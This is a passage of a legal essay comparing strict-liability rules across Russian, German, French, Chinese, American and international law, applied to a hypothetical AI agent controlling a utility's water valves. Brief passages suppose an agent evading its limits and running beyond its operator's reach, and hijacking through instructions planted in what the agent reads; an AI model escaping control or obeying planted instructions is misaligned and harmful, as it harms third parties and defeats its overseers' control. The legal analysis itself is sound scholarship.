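Russian law relies on legal title. Article 1079(1) of the *Civil Code of the Russian Federation* (1996) covers activities especially dangerous to others, such as the use of vehicles, high-voltage electricity, explosives or strong poisons. Whoever possesses the source of increased danger by ownership, by certain management rights, or "on any other lawful grounds" must pay for the harm. Its examples of such grounds are a lease, a power of attorney to drive a vehicle, and an official decision that hands the thing over. Possessors can defend themselves by proving force majeure or the victim's own intent, and courts can reduce the award if the victim was grossly negligent.

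This test greatly helps the victim, who often needs only a contract or a registration document to identify the possessor and need not investigate who was really in charge. But the result depends on the exact wording of the law. Armenia copied the article and then, in 2007, replaced the word "possessor" with "owner", according to Shubina and Filippova (2020), in *Comparative Analysis of the Legal Regulation of Civil Liability for Harm Caused*. This moved liability from the firm that rents a machine to the firm that owns it.

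Shubina and Filippova also describe a case from the Chelyabinsk region. Wild bees got into a beekeeper's hive, and his own bees flew off and stung his elderly neighbours, who needed long treatment, and their pregnant sheepdog, which died. Russia's Supreme Court concluded that the swarm was a source of increased danger in the beekeeper's possession, and made him pay regardless of fault.

A licence to run a copy of a model is a lawful ground much like a lease, so the utility would possess the copy that caused the surge. The developer still has the original and the software firm may have kept its own copy, but neither of those copies closed any valves. The cloud company has the utility's copy on its disks but has no right to use it.

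Suppose instead that the utility uses the model through the developer's interface. The utility then has no copy, only a right to send requests and get answers. The developer owns the model and runs it on computers it controls, so the developer looks like the possessor. The utility's contract could count as another lawful ground, but that seems a strained reading, since a taxi passenger also has a contract and chooses the destination without possessing the taxi.

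### The person who carries on the activity

In the United States, strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities falls on the person who "carries on" the activity. Both Restatements use those words. So does Article 5:101 of the Principles of European Tort Law, a model code by a group of scholars. *Strict Liability in the Principles of European Tort Law* (Oertel, 2024) reproduces the article. None of these provisions defines "carries on".

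In blasting cases, the definition of a possessor hardly matters. Open Casebook's *Modern Strict Liability* includes *Spano v. Perini* (1969), in which two contractors digging a tunnel for New York City set off 194 sticks of dynamite 125 feet from a garage in Brooklyn. The garage was a wreck afterwards. The state's highest court held that anyone who blasts must pay for the damage it does to neighbouring property, even without proof of negligence. The city had ordered the tunnel, but the contractors did the blasting, and they were the defendants.

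Hazardous chemicals are a harder case because several parties handle them. Monsanto made PCBs, toxic chemicals used as electrical insulation, and sold them to Westinghouse, whose factory in Bloomington, Indiana, let them get into the city's sewers and landfills. In *City of Bloomington, Indiana v. Westinghouse Electric Corporation* (Cummings, 1989), a federal appeals court held that Monsanto was not strictly liable because it had no control over the waste, and that if anyone carried on a dangerous activity, it was Westinghouse.

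Judge Cudahy dissented. He thought the court should ask whether Monsanto had participated in the activity, because a manufacturer almost by definition loses control of a product when it sells it, so a control test automatically lets manufacturers off. Besides selling the product, Monsanto had put warnings on it, taken back used fluid and told Westinghouse how to keep PCBs out of the water. The majority replied that it would be perverse to hold these efforts against Monsanto when a company that sold the chemicals and did nothing more would be safer from liability.

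An AI developer that serves a model through its own interface is still running it when the accident happens, so it might carry on the activity even under the majority's control test. A developer that licenses out copies it cannot see or stop, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov, is closer to Monsanto. If courts adopted Cudahy's participation test, such a developer could lower its risk by offering less advice and fewer safety updates, or by releasing the weights and no longer supporting the model. The control test creates a similar incentive, since a developer can avoid meeting it by giving up control.

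The leading case, *Indiana Harbor Belt R. Co. v. American Cyanamid Co* (Posner, 1990), came from the same court a year later. It concerned a spill of acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable chemical, at a railway yard near Chicago. American Cyanamid had made the chemical and loaded 20,000 gallons into a leased tank car. One railway took the car to the yard, where a small switching line was to pass it to another railway for the trip to New Jersey. The car leaked, the authorities evacuated nearby homes, and the clean-up cost the switching line $981,022.75. The trial judge held Cyanamid strictly liable as the shipper. The appeals court reversed and sent the case back for a trial on negligence.

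Posner wrote that abnormal dangerousness is "a property not of substances, but of activities". The relevant activity was therefore transporting acrylonitrile by rail through a populated area, not making a chemical that others might later spill. He also thought that negligence law could deal with the accident. Acrylonitrile does not eat through a sound tank car, so someone had presumably failed to maintain or inspect the car properly. He doubted that strict liability would lead shippers to avoid Chicago, because the railway network runs through big cities and a detour would be longer and possibly no safer.

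The opinion has been widely influential. Sykes (2007) calls it "standard teaching fare" in torts courses, and a federal court in Nebraska followed it in a 2005 case about hydrogen sulfide (Tort Law, *Causes of Action Under § 519 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts*, 2016).

The distinction between substances and activities favours the AI developer, because a model's weights do nothing on a disk and become dangerous when someone connects them to valves. But the rest of Posner's reasoning fits the water utility badly. He rejected strict liability largely because ordinary care would have prevented the leak, whereas everyone was careful in the utility's accident. The accident is closer to his example of a good case for strict liability, *Guille v. Swan* (1822), in which a balloonist landed in a New York vegetable garden and the crowd that ran to help trampled the plants. The balloonist had not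 been careless, since nobody then could steer a balloon to an exact landing place, but he still had to pay.

### Things and activities

To assign liability for a thing, a court identifies the object that caused the harm and looks for its keeper, custodian or titleholder. Liability for an activity requires the court to describe what was going on and decide who was doing it. The two approaches give the same result for a contractor who owns the dynamite and sets it off, but they can give different results when one firm owns a machine and another uses it.

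Büyüksagis and van Boom think that legislatures should base strict liability on things rather than activities, because almost anything can count as an activity and courts are poor at ranking activities by danger. They report that, under the Italian and Portuguese clauses on dangerous activities, courts have classed storing personal data as dangerous but not operating a cash machine, and have ruled both ways on operating a water conduit. They would prefer a chart of dangerous substances and emissions, so that firms and insurers know in advance what is covered.

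A chart would work better for chemicals than for AI models. Acrylonitrile is toxic wherever it is, while the same model can tutor children in one place and control a city's water valves in another. Listing the model would subject the tutoring company to strict liability for no good reason, and leaving it off would exempt the water utility from that liability. The chart could list combinations, such as a model with control over water mains, but it would then be a list of activities.

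An activity rule also adapts more easily to new technology. Under the Hungarian Civil Code, a person who pursues an activity "that is considered dangerous" is strictly liable, and the courts decide which activities qualify. A German victim would have to wait for a statute imposing strict liability. Pusztahelyi (2019), in *Liability for Intelligent Robots from the Viewpoint of the Strict Liability Rule*, considers the Hungarian clause flexible enough to cover harm caused by AI.

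Russian law mixes the two approaches in one article. The Supreme Court said in 2010 that a source of increased danger is an activity, but the code makes its possessor liable. Shubina and Filippova point out that a person can possess an object and hand it over to somebody else, but cannot do either with an activity. They report growing support among Russian scholars for treating the source as an object. The dispute matters for the utility's agent because a firm that uses a model through an interface carries on an activity without possessing any object that could be the source.

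The "carries on" rules are also weak because both the *Restatement (Third)* and the European Principles exclude activities in common usage. Shavell (2024) calls this exclusion a serious policy mistake, because strict liability could reduce accidents from common dangerous activities too. Oertel explains that the European drafters disagreed sharply about how far strict liability should go, so their clause covers much less than most European countries' own laws. A separate article of the Principles allows national law to add categories.

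The keeper test has no such exclusion. German law holds vehicle keepers strictly liable even though driving is common. If valve agents become standard equipment, an American court could decide that the utility no longer carries on an abnormally dangerous activity, but a keeper statute for AI agents would still apply to the utility.

### The water utility under each test

The table applies the tests to the utility's accident, in which the utility runs a licensed copy of the model on rented computers, and to a variant in which it uses the model through the developer's interface. The table assumes that strict liability applies to AI.

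| Test | Licensed copy | Developer's interface |
|---|---|---|
| German keeper | Utility | Utility, perhaps with the developer |
| French custody | Utility | Utility, unless the developer kept too much of the control |
| French custody, divided | Software firm or developer for the model, utility for its use | The same, with a stronger case against the developer |
| Russian title | Utility | Developer |
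| "Carries on" | Utility | Utility, perhaps with the developer |

With a licensed copy, every test except divided custody makes the utility the possessor. This helps the plant's owner, who can sue one local firm without proving anything about training. It does less to make models safer, because the utility cannot retrain the model and the developer, which shaped most of its behaviour, pays the victim nothing.

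The tests disagree most when the developer itself runs the model. The Russian test makes the developer the possessor, because the developer has the title and the utility holds nothing. The German test still makes the utility the keeper, because the utility uses the agent for its own account and decides what the agent may access. The German answer seems better for this accident, because the utility, unlike the developer, knew that the plant shared the main. The Russian answer would be better if the agent had used the developer's computers to attack a stranger, because the developer could have blocked the requests and the utility might not have noticed them.

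None of the tests picks the engineer or the cloud company as the possessor, because the engineer acts for the utility and the cloud company does not decide what the agent does. *Rhodes v. MacHugh* (2015), a case in Open Casebook, involved a rather similar arrangement. A Washington farmer let a friend keep a ram on his land, and the ram knocked the farmer down and broke five of his ribs. The farmer sued the friend as the ram's owner, and nobody suggested that the farmer had become its keeper by providing the field.

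### Whether anyone controls an autonomous agent

One objection to all of these tests is that keepers, custodians and operators answer for things because they control them, and nobody controls an autonomous agent. The utility asked for steady pressure, and the agent chose every valve movement. If control means knowing what the agent will do next, none of the five parties had it.

But courts have never required that kind of control. The beekeeper didn't choose whom his bees would sting. In 1964 the Cour de cassation held that a driver who lost consciousness in an epileptic fit still had custody of the car. In 1984 it held that a three-year-old had the use, direction and control of a stick that injured a playmate's eye, though no one supposes that the child foresaw the injury. The Russian Supreme Court's 2010 definition covers any activity that is more likely to cause harm because people cannot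 fully control it. Since lack of full control is the reason for the liability, it can hardly be a defence.

The ram case shows that unpredictability can be a defence. MacHugh had picked the ram as the friendliest of three. He won because in Washington the owner of a domestic animal is strictly liable only after learning that it is abnormally dangerous. The *Restatement (Third)* has no such condition for wild animals. An AI agent that passed every test before deployment looks rather like the friendly ram, so a utility's lawyers could argue that strict liability should wait for some warning sign. But that argument is about whether strict liability should apply at all, and it doesn't make anyone else the agent's keeper.

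The tests require the power to decide whether to use the thing, for what purpose, within what limits, and when to stop. The utility had this power. Its staff could cap how fast the valves closed without foreseeing the sequence of valve movements.

The objection is stronger against French custody, which includes control as a separate element. If an agent can wreck the pumps within two seconds and an engineer needs a minute to react, the power to stop it is of little use. The utility's power then lies almost entirely in the permissions and limits it set beforehand, and those would have to be enough for custody. They would not be enough if the agent had evaded its limits and kept running on computers the utility could not reach.

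## Leasing and lending: when possession passes by agreement

Owners of dangerous machines often let other people use them, so lawmakers have had to decide when a lease makes the customer the possessor. For vehicles, the answer often depends on who supplies the driver. The question is similar for AI, because a developer can either run a model for the utility or hand over a copy.

### Hire with and without a driver

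The *Civil Code of the Russian Federation* has separate rules for two kinds of vehicle lease. In a lease with a crew, the lessor supplies the vehicle together with people to drive and maintain it. In a lease without a crew, the customer gets only the vehicle and has to drive, maintain and insure it. If a vehicle leased without a crew injures a stranger, Article 648 makes the customer pay. If the vehicle came with a crew, Article 640 makes the lessor pay, and the lessor can recover the money by proving that the customer was at fault. (The English translation has "leaseholder" instead of "lessor" in Article 640, a slip that would have customers claiming money back from themselves.)

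Russia's Supreme Court applied Article 640 to an excavator in 2026. The construction company MSU-1 had hired a backhoe loader and its driver from Gorodok for a week's work in Moscow. On the fourth day the machine ran over almost 2.9 kilometres of aluminium profile belonging to another company, GrandTorg, which sued MSU-1 for about 698,000 roubles. The lower courts reasoned that the contract was a lease and that MSU-1 therefore possessed the machine, according to the order that referred the case for a hearing (Верховный Суд РФ, *Определение № 305-ЭС26-3738*, 2026). The Supreme Court overturned their decisions, holding that a vehicle hired out with its crew stays in the owner's possession, according to the legal news agency RAPSI (РАПСИ, *ВС уточнил, кто отвечает за причиненный арендованным экскаватором ущерб*, 2026). The trial court now has to establish who was operating the machine and on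 what legal basis.

Under Article 635, the drivers work for the lessor and follow its orders about driving and technical operation, but they follow the customer's orders about the commercial use of the vehicle. MSU-1 could tell the driver where to dig a trench but not how to steer. Under Article 640, choosing the job does not make the customer liable to strangers unless the customer also supplies the driver.

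The length of a lease matters less in Russia than in Germany. The Russian consumer agency Роспотребнадзор treats car-sharing as a form of vehicle lease in *Ответственность арендатора транспортного средства* (2020), so someone who takes a shared car for twenty minutes can become its possessor. In Germany, a long-term lease can make the customer the keeper, as in the 1983 case about a leased car. But a firm that rents out cars by the day generally remains a keeper, because it still pays for their upkeep and soon gets them back.

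Permission to drive is not enough to transfer possession. In another Russian case from 2026, a driver using someone else's car wrecked a woman's car. The trial court ordered the driver to pay about 1.5 million roubles and rejected the claim against the owner of the car the driver was using. The Supreme Court overturned this too, according to РАПСИ's *Отдавший ключи собственник автомобиля все равно несет ответственность* (2026). Handing over the keys and registration papers shows only that the owner allowed the driver to use the car. To avoid liability, owners have to prove that they transferred possession in the way the law requires.

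A car's registration does not settle who possesses it. In *Определение № 56-КГ24-16-К9* (2025), Russia's Supreme Court overturned a judgment against a woman whose husband had damaged a Lexus while driving a car registered in her name. Spouses normally own jointly what they acquire during the marriage, so either of them could lawfully possess the car. The name on an AI account could be just as misleading if a parent company signs up and a subsidiary runs the agent.

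Employees can drive a vehicle without legally possessing it. Under 2010 guidance from Russia's Supreme Court, someone paid to drive on another person's instructions is a lawful road user but not the vehicle's possessor. German law holds the keeper strictly liable, though the driver is also liable unless they prove they were not at fault.

### The Rome Convention

The *Convention on Damage Caused by Foreign Aircraft to Third Parties* (1952), usually called the Rome Convention, has more detailed rules on lending. It covers damage that foreign aircraft do to people and property on the ground. It came into force in 1958. The International Civil Aviation Organization lists 51 parties, which do not include the United States.

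Victims have to prove only that an aircraft in flight, or something falling from it, caused the damage. The operator then has to pay. Under the Rome Convention, a court can work out who is liable in five steps:

1. The operator is whoever was making use of the aircraft at the time. A company makes use of an aircraft through its staff, including staff who exceed their authority in the course of their work.
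2. If the person who supplied the aircraft, directly or through others, kept control of its navigation, that person is the operator instead.
3. The court presumes that the registered owner is the operator. The owner can rebut this by proving that somebody else was and, where procedure allows, taking steps to bring that person into the case.
4. If the operator did not have the exclusive right to use the aircraft for more than fourteen days, the supplier is jointly and severally liable with the operator.
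5. If someone used the aircraft without the consent of the person entitled to control its navigation, both are jointly and severally liable. The person entitled to control it can avoid this by proving that they took due care to prevent the use.

Suppose a farm hires a foreign crop-spraying plane, which crashes into a neighbour's barn. If the owner sent its own pilot and kept control of the navigation, the owner is the operator, however long the hire lasts. If the farm hired only the plane, for ten days, the farm is the operator, but the neighbour can collect the full amount from either the farm or the owner. If the farm hired the plane exclusively for three months, only the farm is liable, even if the crash happens on the second day, because the fourteen-day threshold applies to the full length of the farm's right to use the plane. If the owner could take the plane back at weekends during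 those three months, the farm's right was not exclusive and the owner is liable as well.

The Convention gives no reason for the fourteen-day rule, but a plausible one is that short-term customers are harder to trace and less likely to carry their own insurance. The owner also maintained the plane until a few days ago and will soon do so again.

The neighbour's claim is capped, usually according to the weight of the aircraft. Under the original limits, the cap for a 3,000-kilogram plane was 1.3 million gold francs, the value of about 77 kilograms of gold. The cap is no higher when the neighbour can sue both the owner and the farm. There is no cap for someone who wrongfully takes and uses an aircraft, or for an operator who meant to cause the damage. A protocol signed in 1978 changed the caps but not the rules on short hires and unauthorised use.

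Article 9 rules out all other claims against the operator and the owner, except for intentional damage. So if the owner hires out a badly maintained plane for three months and proves that the farm was operating it, the neighbour cannot recover anything from the owner. Article 10 leaves open whether the farm can recover from the owner. The neighbour has one liable party, the farm, and does not need to investigate the plane's maintenance. The farm has a reason to investigate it and seek recourse from the owner, but this puts pressure on the owner only if the farm has a good claim under its contract or national law.

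### American shields for lessors

Congress gives aircraft owners much more protection. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 44112. Limitation of liability* (2020), a lessor, owner or lender with a security interest in the aircraft is liable for accidents only if it had "actual possession or operational control". This overrides state laws that would make owners pay for what other people do with their aircraft.

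Antonecchia (2025), in *Court Invokes Federal Statute Protecting Aircraft Owners from Certain Liabilities*, describes a case from New Mexico. In December 2022 a plane on its way to a buyer in California stopped to refuel. It had no electric starter, so the crew turned the propeller by hand. They lost control of the plane, and it hit another one. The seller still owned the plane, as the sale was not complete, and had approved the flight. Federal rules define operational control as "the exercise of authority over initiating, conducting, or terminating a flight". The court held that giving permission for a flight was not operational control, and dismissed the claim against the seller.

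The Russian car owner had also done little more than give permission, but the result was the opposite because the court assumed that owners possess their cars, and permission did not show that possession had passed to someone else. The American court required evidence that the owner possessed or controlled the plane, and permission was not enough. If an AI developer has done no more than approve a customer, the court's starting point could decide the case.

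Courts once disagreed about whether the aircraft statute covered claims for people on board. In *Vreeland v. Ferrer* (2011), Florida's highest court allowed a claim over a passenger's death under a state doctrine that makes owners of dangerous machines liable for harm caused by the people they entrust them to. Congress clarified in 2018 that the statute's protection from liability applies whether or not the victim was on board. The statute defines a lessor as someone who leases an aircraft for at least 30 days, but sets no minimum rental period for owners. An owner who rents out a plane for an afternoon may therefore be protected, whereas the Rome Convention would make that owner jointly liable.

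The Graves Amendment of 2005 gives car-rental firms similar protection. A firm that rents or leases vehicles as a business is not liable for a customer's accident merely because it owns the car. But it can still be liable for its own negligence, such as renting out a car with bad brakes, and states can still require insurance.

The aircraft statute has no such exception for negligence. *District Court Holds That 49 U.S.C. § 44112 Preempts State Tort Claims* (2022) reports on a suit accusing a trust company of failing to warn about the effects of ageing on a plane or to repair its defects. The court held that the statute overrode the claims. *For the record out of your control*, an article from the American pilots' association AOPA, warns owners that some courts may still interpret their protection differently.

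Neither statute gives the victim anyone else to sue, so the victim may get little or nothing if the customer has no money and too little insurance. The statutes do not mention manufacturers, whom victims can still sue over defects. This matters for AI because the developer is usually both the manufacturer and the lessor. A similar shield for AI developers would need to specify whether it covered claims about the model itself or only claims about how customers used it.

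### Model access as a lease

Using a model through the developer's interface resembles hiring a vehicle with a crew. The utility decides what the agent is for, much as MSU-1 decided what the excavator should dig. The developer keeps the model running, monitors requests and can withdraw the model. Under a rule like Article 640, the developer would compensate the neighbouring plant for its wrecked pumps and could then recover the money from the utility by proving that the utility was at fault. But everyone took reasonable care in the utility's accident, so the developer would bear the whole loss.

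This would give the developer a strong reason to make its model safer. The utility would have a reason to take ordinary precautions, because it would face a recourse claim if it didn't, but little reason to do more or to ask whether an agent should control those valves at all. That is a weakness here, because only the utility knew about the shared main.

The Rome Convention would handle this better. Control over the agent's "navigation" is arguably divided, since the developer shapes how the agent makes decisions and the utility sets its limits. If a court decided that the developer had not kept enough control to be the operator, the utility would be the operator. But customers of a shared model never have an exclusive right to use it, so the developer would remain jointly liable even on a five-year contract, and the plant's owner could sue either company. Software firms often resell access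 to a developer's model, and because the second step includes the words "directly or through others", the developer could be the operator even without a contract with the utility.

Downloaded weights are more like a vehicle hired without a crew, so the better comparison is Article 648, which would make the utility pay. One might object that the model is itself the crew, since the developer trained it to make its own decisions, and that the developer should therefore pay under Article 640, like a lessor who supplies an excavator with a driver. But Article 635 assumes that the crew keeps taking orders from the lessor during the hire. Once the utility has its own copy, the developer can no longer give the model orders, watch it work or stop it. Anthropic was in this position with the models it supplied to the Department of War.

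A licence that expires after a year resembles a lease, whereas releasing an open-weight model to everyone is closer to a sale or a gift. Sellers don't expect to get the thing back, so the rules that keep lessors liable don't apply to them. They remain liable only as manufacturers.

Copies that nobody is running are simpler. In October 2026 Russia's Supreme Court ruled on the death of a driver who was hit while setting out a warning sign beside his broken-down car. The court's *ВС РФ разъяснил условия привлечения к ответственности владельца источника повышенной опасности* reports its view that a vehicle is a source of increased danger only while in operation. If courts took the same view of AI, they could ignore any copy stored unused on a disk.

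Fine-tuning on the developer's servers falls in between. It is a bit like hiring a crane with its driver and then sending the driver on a training course you chose. The developer still runs the model, so a rule like Article 640 would make the developer pay the victim. The developer could then recover the money if it proves that the fine-tuner chose the training data carelessly. This arrangement has a practical advantage because the developer holds much of the evidence that the plant's owner lacks.

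If another company serves the model, as Microsoft does with OpenAI's models, that company supplies something like the crane's crew, because it runs the model and can cut off a customer. A cloud company that only rents out computers is more like the owner of the garage where the crane is kept overnight.

As under the control test in the Monsanto case, developers could reduce their liability by giving up control. A developer that runs the model itself would be liable under Article 640, while one that hands over the weights would not. The US definition of operational control creates a similar incentive, because a developer that screens every request and blocks some exercises authority over how the agent runs, while one that only approves its customers looks more like the seller in New Mexico. The fourteen-day rule is better in this respect because it keeps the lender liable on short hires even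 if the lender has no control.

### Copies that never come back

An aircraft's owner normally gets it back at the end of a hire, and can then look for cracks, check how the customer treated it and refuse to hire to that customer again. A customer cannot return a model's weights in this way. It can delete its copy, but the developer may have no way to check that it did, or that there was only one copy.

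Under the Rome Convention, a customer who keeps flying a plane after the hire ends becomes an unlawful user, and the owner is jointly liable unless it proves that it took due care. A developer could try to show such care by encrypting the weights or making the software stop when the licence expires. A rule based on the length of the hire is weaker for an open-weight model, because everybody already has permission to use it and there may be nothing to enforce.

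An aircraft can also be in only one place at a time. Its owner can fit in at most 26 two-week hires a year, so the fourteen-day rule never exposes the owner to liability for more than one flight at once. A developer could grant 10,000 two-week licences for the same model on the same day. If the model had a flaw that showed up only in dry weather, many of those copies could cause accidents in the same week. Joint liability for short hires would be a moderate burden on the aircraft's owner but could bankrupt the developer.

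Exclusive use also means something different for a model than for a plane. The owner of a plane gives up using it during an exclusive hire, which is a good sign that control has passed to the customer. The utility may have exclusive use of its own copy of a model, but the developer gives up nothing and can sell another copy a minute later. Hiring out the plane moves an existing danger from one party to another, whereas supplying the model creates a new danger while the developer keeps the old one.

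A lease rule alone is therefore incomplete for AI. It can sensibly identify who possesses the copy that closed the valves, but it does not cover the developer's decision to put 10,000 copies into circulation. A legislature could treat that decision as a separate activity with its own liability. The Future of Life Institute's model bill does something similar by classifying the release of a frontier model as abnormally dangerous in itself.

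It is also harder to trace who possesses an AI model than who possesses an aircraft. An aircraft has a registration mark, and the presumption against the registered owner gives the victim somebody to sue immediately. A similar presumption against developers would give them a reason to record who holds each licensed copy, since they would have to prove that somebody else was running it. The developer of an open-weight model could seldom prove this, so it would pay for accidents with untraceable copies. That seems excessive for a model that drafts letters, though it may be acceptable for one able to attack a power grid.

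### Contract terms and victims

Developers could try to avoid liability with a clause making the customer responsible for any harm. Such a clause can bind the customer but not the owner of the neighbouring plant, who never agreed to it. Under Article 1199 of the French Civil Code, for example, a contract creates obligations only between its parties. The plant's owner can still sue whoever the law treats as the possessor. If that is the developer, it can use the clause to recover the money from the customer, provided that the clause is valid and the customer can pay.

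The contract's labels do not help much in deciding who has possession either. The excavator contract described the arrangement as work and services using the supplier's equipment, but the Russian courts treated it as a lease, and the Supreme Court then looked at who had supplied the driver. Similarly, a developer's terms could call the utility the "operator" without changing who runs the model.

But contracts can indirectly change who is liable to victims, by changing the facts that the law relies on. An owner can hire out a plane without a pilot, or extend an exclusive hire from fourteen days to fifteen. A developer can deliver the weights instead of providing access, and give up its ability to monitor and withdraw the model. A victim who had no say in the contract may then have a different defendant.

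The new defendant may also be poorer. An aircraft owner could set up a company with no assets and lease the plane to it for fifteen days at a time. The Rome Convention partly guards against this by allowing countries to require insurance from the operators of foreign aircraft. If the operator goes bankrupt, victims can sue the insurer directly. A lease rule for AI would need a similar safeguard. Otherwise, a developer could license its most dangerous model to a shell company, and the plant's owner would have a claim against a company that couldn't pay.

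## Theft, hijacking and escape: when control is lost

The owner of a leased excavator knows who has it, but a thief often disappears, leaving anyone harmed by the stolen machine without a defendant they can find. The previous possessor is much easier to find, so it matters a lot whether that possessor is still liable. Some laws make only the taker liable. Others also make the previous possessor liable if its carelessness allowed the theft, and a stricter version requires the previous possessor to prove that it was careful. The strictest rule makes the previous possessor liable however careful it was.

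### Only the taker pays

On Christmas Eve 1929, a thief stole Dr Franck's car from a street in Nancy, where Franck's son had parked it, and that night ran over and killed a postman. Nobody ever identified the thief, and the postman's family sued Franck as the car's custodian. In 1941 the Cour de cassation held that Franck no longer had custody of the car because he had lost its use, direction and control. Strict liability had passed to the thief, but the family could still try to prove that Franck had been careless.

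French law has since dealt with much of this problem through insurance. According to French Business Law, compulsory motor policies must also cover the liability of people who drive a vehicle or have custody of it without authorisation. Without similar insurance for AI, victims of a stolen model would have a claim under the Franck rule but could seldom collect on it.

Taking a thing does not automatically relieve its owner of custody, and this limit on the rule matters for AI. Delebecque explains in *La responsabilité civile* that owners generally keep custody of a thing that someone else uses if they can still control how it is used. In 2020 the Cour de cassation held that an eleven-year-old who had used a gun without its owners' permission had not acquired the powers of direction and control over the gun, which the owners could have secured or locked away.

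### The old possessor's care matters

Under Article 1079(2) of the Russian Civil Code, the possessor of a source of increased danger is not liable if they prove that it left their possession through other people's unlawful acts. The people who took it are liable instead. If the possessor was also at fault, for example by failing to guard it properly, a court can hold both liable.

Section 7(3) of the German Road Traffic Act is similar. Someone who uses a vehicle without the keeper's knowledge and consent is liable in the keeper's place, but the keeper remains liable too if the keeper's fault made the use possible. A keeper who leaves the key in an unlocked car will probably have to pay for the damage the thief causes with it.

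It is much harder to judge whether an AI company guarded its servers well than whether an owner locked a car, because the company has nearly all the evidence. A court can reduce this problem by shifting the burden of proof, as a court in East Cameroon did under the same code article that the French court applied to Franck. A man had lent his car to an acquaintance, whose nephew stole it. The court held that the theft would excuse the owner only if he showed that it was unavoidable, which he could hardly do because the police had found that the car had no security key. The Supreme Court of East Cameroon let the judgment stand in 1972, treating custody as a question of fact for the lower court (AHJUCAF, 2023).

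China's Civil Code reverses the burden of proof. Under Article 1242, a person who illegally possesses a highly dangerous object must pay for the harm it causes. The owner or manager is jointly and severally liable unless they prove they took a high degree of care to prevent the taking. Under Article 1241, the owner of a highly dangerous object that has been lost or abandoned must pay for the harm it causes and has no such defence. If the owner had entrusted the object to a manager, the manager pays, and the owner is jointly liable if at fault.

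Chinese law is less strict with car owners. Under Article 1215, the thief is liable for an accident with a stolen car, and the owner does not have to prove anything. China's legislature demands more of people who keep highly dangerous things than of car owners, and a similar distinction seems sensible for AI.

### The old possessor pays regardless

On 7 December 1973, about 80,000 pounds of explosives blew up in a storage magazine outside Anchorage, damaging buildings more than two miles away. Four young men had broken in, set a charge and fled, apparently to hide their theft of explosives from the magazine a day or two earlier. Du Pont leased the magazine from the federal government, and Yukon Equipment operated it. Both companies argued that they should not have to pay for a deliberate crime by strangers.

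Writing for the Supreme Court of Alaska in *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund Ins. Co*, Matthews (1978) rejected that argument. The companies knew of at least six earlier break-ins, and it is not very extraordinary for thieves to destroy a building to hide a theft. An explosion was also the very danger created by storing explosives in the magazine. The court thought that a business that creates an unusual risk for its own benefit should bear the loss, rather than neighbours whose only connection with the business is the damage. Making liability depend on whether the companies had foreseen the details of the crime would defeat the purpose of strict liability.

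The last reason would apply even to a first break-in, but the others are narrower. If the thieves had blown up a house in Fairbanks with the explosives they had already carried off, the neighbours' lawyers could not have argued that storing the explosives had created a risk of explosion at that house. English law is less strict even about harm close to the source, because a stranger's deliberate act is a defence to liability under *Rylands v. Fletcher*. In *Rickards v. Lothian* (1913), somebody had blocked a washbasin on an upper floor and left the tap running. The Privy Council held that the building's occupier did not have to pay for the stock damaged by the flood below.

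Under section 26 of Germany's Atomic Energy Act, people who lose possession of radioactive material without passing it to someone entitled to hold it remain liable as if they still had it. A hospital whose radiation source is stolen therefore remains liable for it. The section excuses accidents that nobody could have avoided with all due care, but only if the protective equipment had no defect and did not fail. A successful theft will often mean that the equipment did fail, so the exception would not apply.

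The keeper of a wild animal is even less likely to be excused. Under the *Restatement (Second)*, the keeper of a tiger must pay for the harm it does after escaping, however strong the cage was. Article 1243 of the French Civil Code makes the owner or user of any animal liable for the harm it causes, whether it was in their custody or had strayed or escaped.

### Stolen weights

A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model for any purpose and strip out its safety training. Under the reasoning in Franck, the thief, not the developer, has custody of the stolen copy. The Russian and German approaches would also hold the developer liable if the injured person could show that poor security made the theft possible. The Chinese approach would make the developer jointly liable unless it proved a high degree of care. These outcomes depend on courts or legislatures extending the rules to AI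 and, in particular, accepting that a copy of a model can count as a dangerous object.

The Franck rule is less attractive for stolen weights than for a stolen car. Franck knew at once that something was wrong because his car was gone, but a developer still has its model after the theft and may not notice for months. Unlike a car, weights can be copied, so the developer can never be sure that it has recovered every copy. The thief may also be a foreign government or a criminal group that no victim can sue.

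*Yukon Equipment* only partly supports making the developer pay regardless. The court's general reason applies, because the developer created an unusual risk for its own benefit. But a stolen model does its damage away from where it was stored, like explosives that thieves have carried off. An American court could extend the case to cover this, or decide that the danger of storing weights ended when somebody else began to use them.

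The thieves may also copy the weights from someone other than the developer, such as the water utility, which holds a licensed copy and has a two-person IT department. A reasonable approach, suggested by the Chinese rule on lost objects, which distinguishes owners from managers, would make the utility primarily responsible for guarding its copy. The developer would share the liability if it had given a dangerous model to a customer that plainly could not protect it.

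Liability for stolen weights should probably also end at some point. Under the *Restatement (Second)*, a keeper stops being strictly liable for a native animal such as a fox once it has escaped and returned to the wild, because it then adds little to the danger that neighbours already faced from local foxes. The keeper of a tiger that escapes in Indiana remains strictly liable because tigers are not native there. Similarly, a stolen model adds a great deal of danger while nothing comparable is available, but much less once anyone can download an equally capable model.

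### Hijacked agents

An outsider can also take over an agent without stealing the model, for instance by getting into the account that controls it or planting false instructions in something it reads. If a hijacker makes the valve agent close two main valves and wreck the neighbouring plant's pumps, the agent is still running on computers the utility rents, with permissions the utility gave it.

The German approach would make the hijacker pay, and the utility too if it was at fault. Vietnam's AI law has its own rule on hijacking. The French answer is less certain, because the hijacker directs the agent but the utility may still be able to switch it off or cap the speed of the valves. If it can, the reasoning in the gun case suggests that the utility keeps custody. If the hijacker has locked the utility out, the case is closer to Franck.

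*Yukon Equipment* is a closer analogy for hijacking than for stolen weights, because the Alaska thieves set off a danger that the companies had assembled on the site, and a hijacker does much the same. A surge is the kind of harm to expect from an agent that controls valves, whether the agent causes it by mistake or a criminal causes it deliberately.

This would be a good result for the plant's owner, who could sue without learning how the hijacker got in. It would also affect whether the utility lets an agent that controls valves read emails from strangers, a decision only the utility can make. But it would give the developer too little reason to train its models to ignore planted instructions. The utility could put some pressure on the developer through its contract, especially if it could choose between several models.

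### Users who break the terms

A subscriber who promises not to attack anyone and then uses an agent to wipe a stranger's files has broken the terms of use but has not stolen the agent, because the developer gave the subscriber access. German law also distinguishes the equivalent case with cars from theft. Under section 7(3), the user does not replace the keeper as the person liable if the keeper entrusted the vehicle to the user. If a man borrows a car to go shopping and drives it to the coast instead, the keeper remains liable for any accident he causes on the way.

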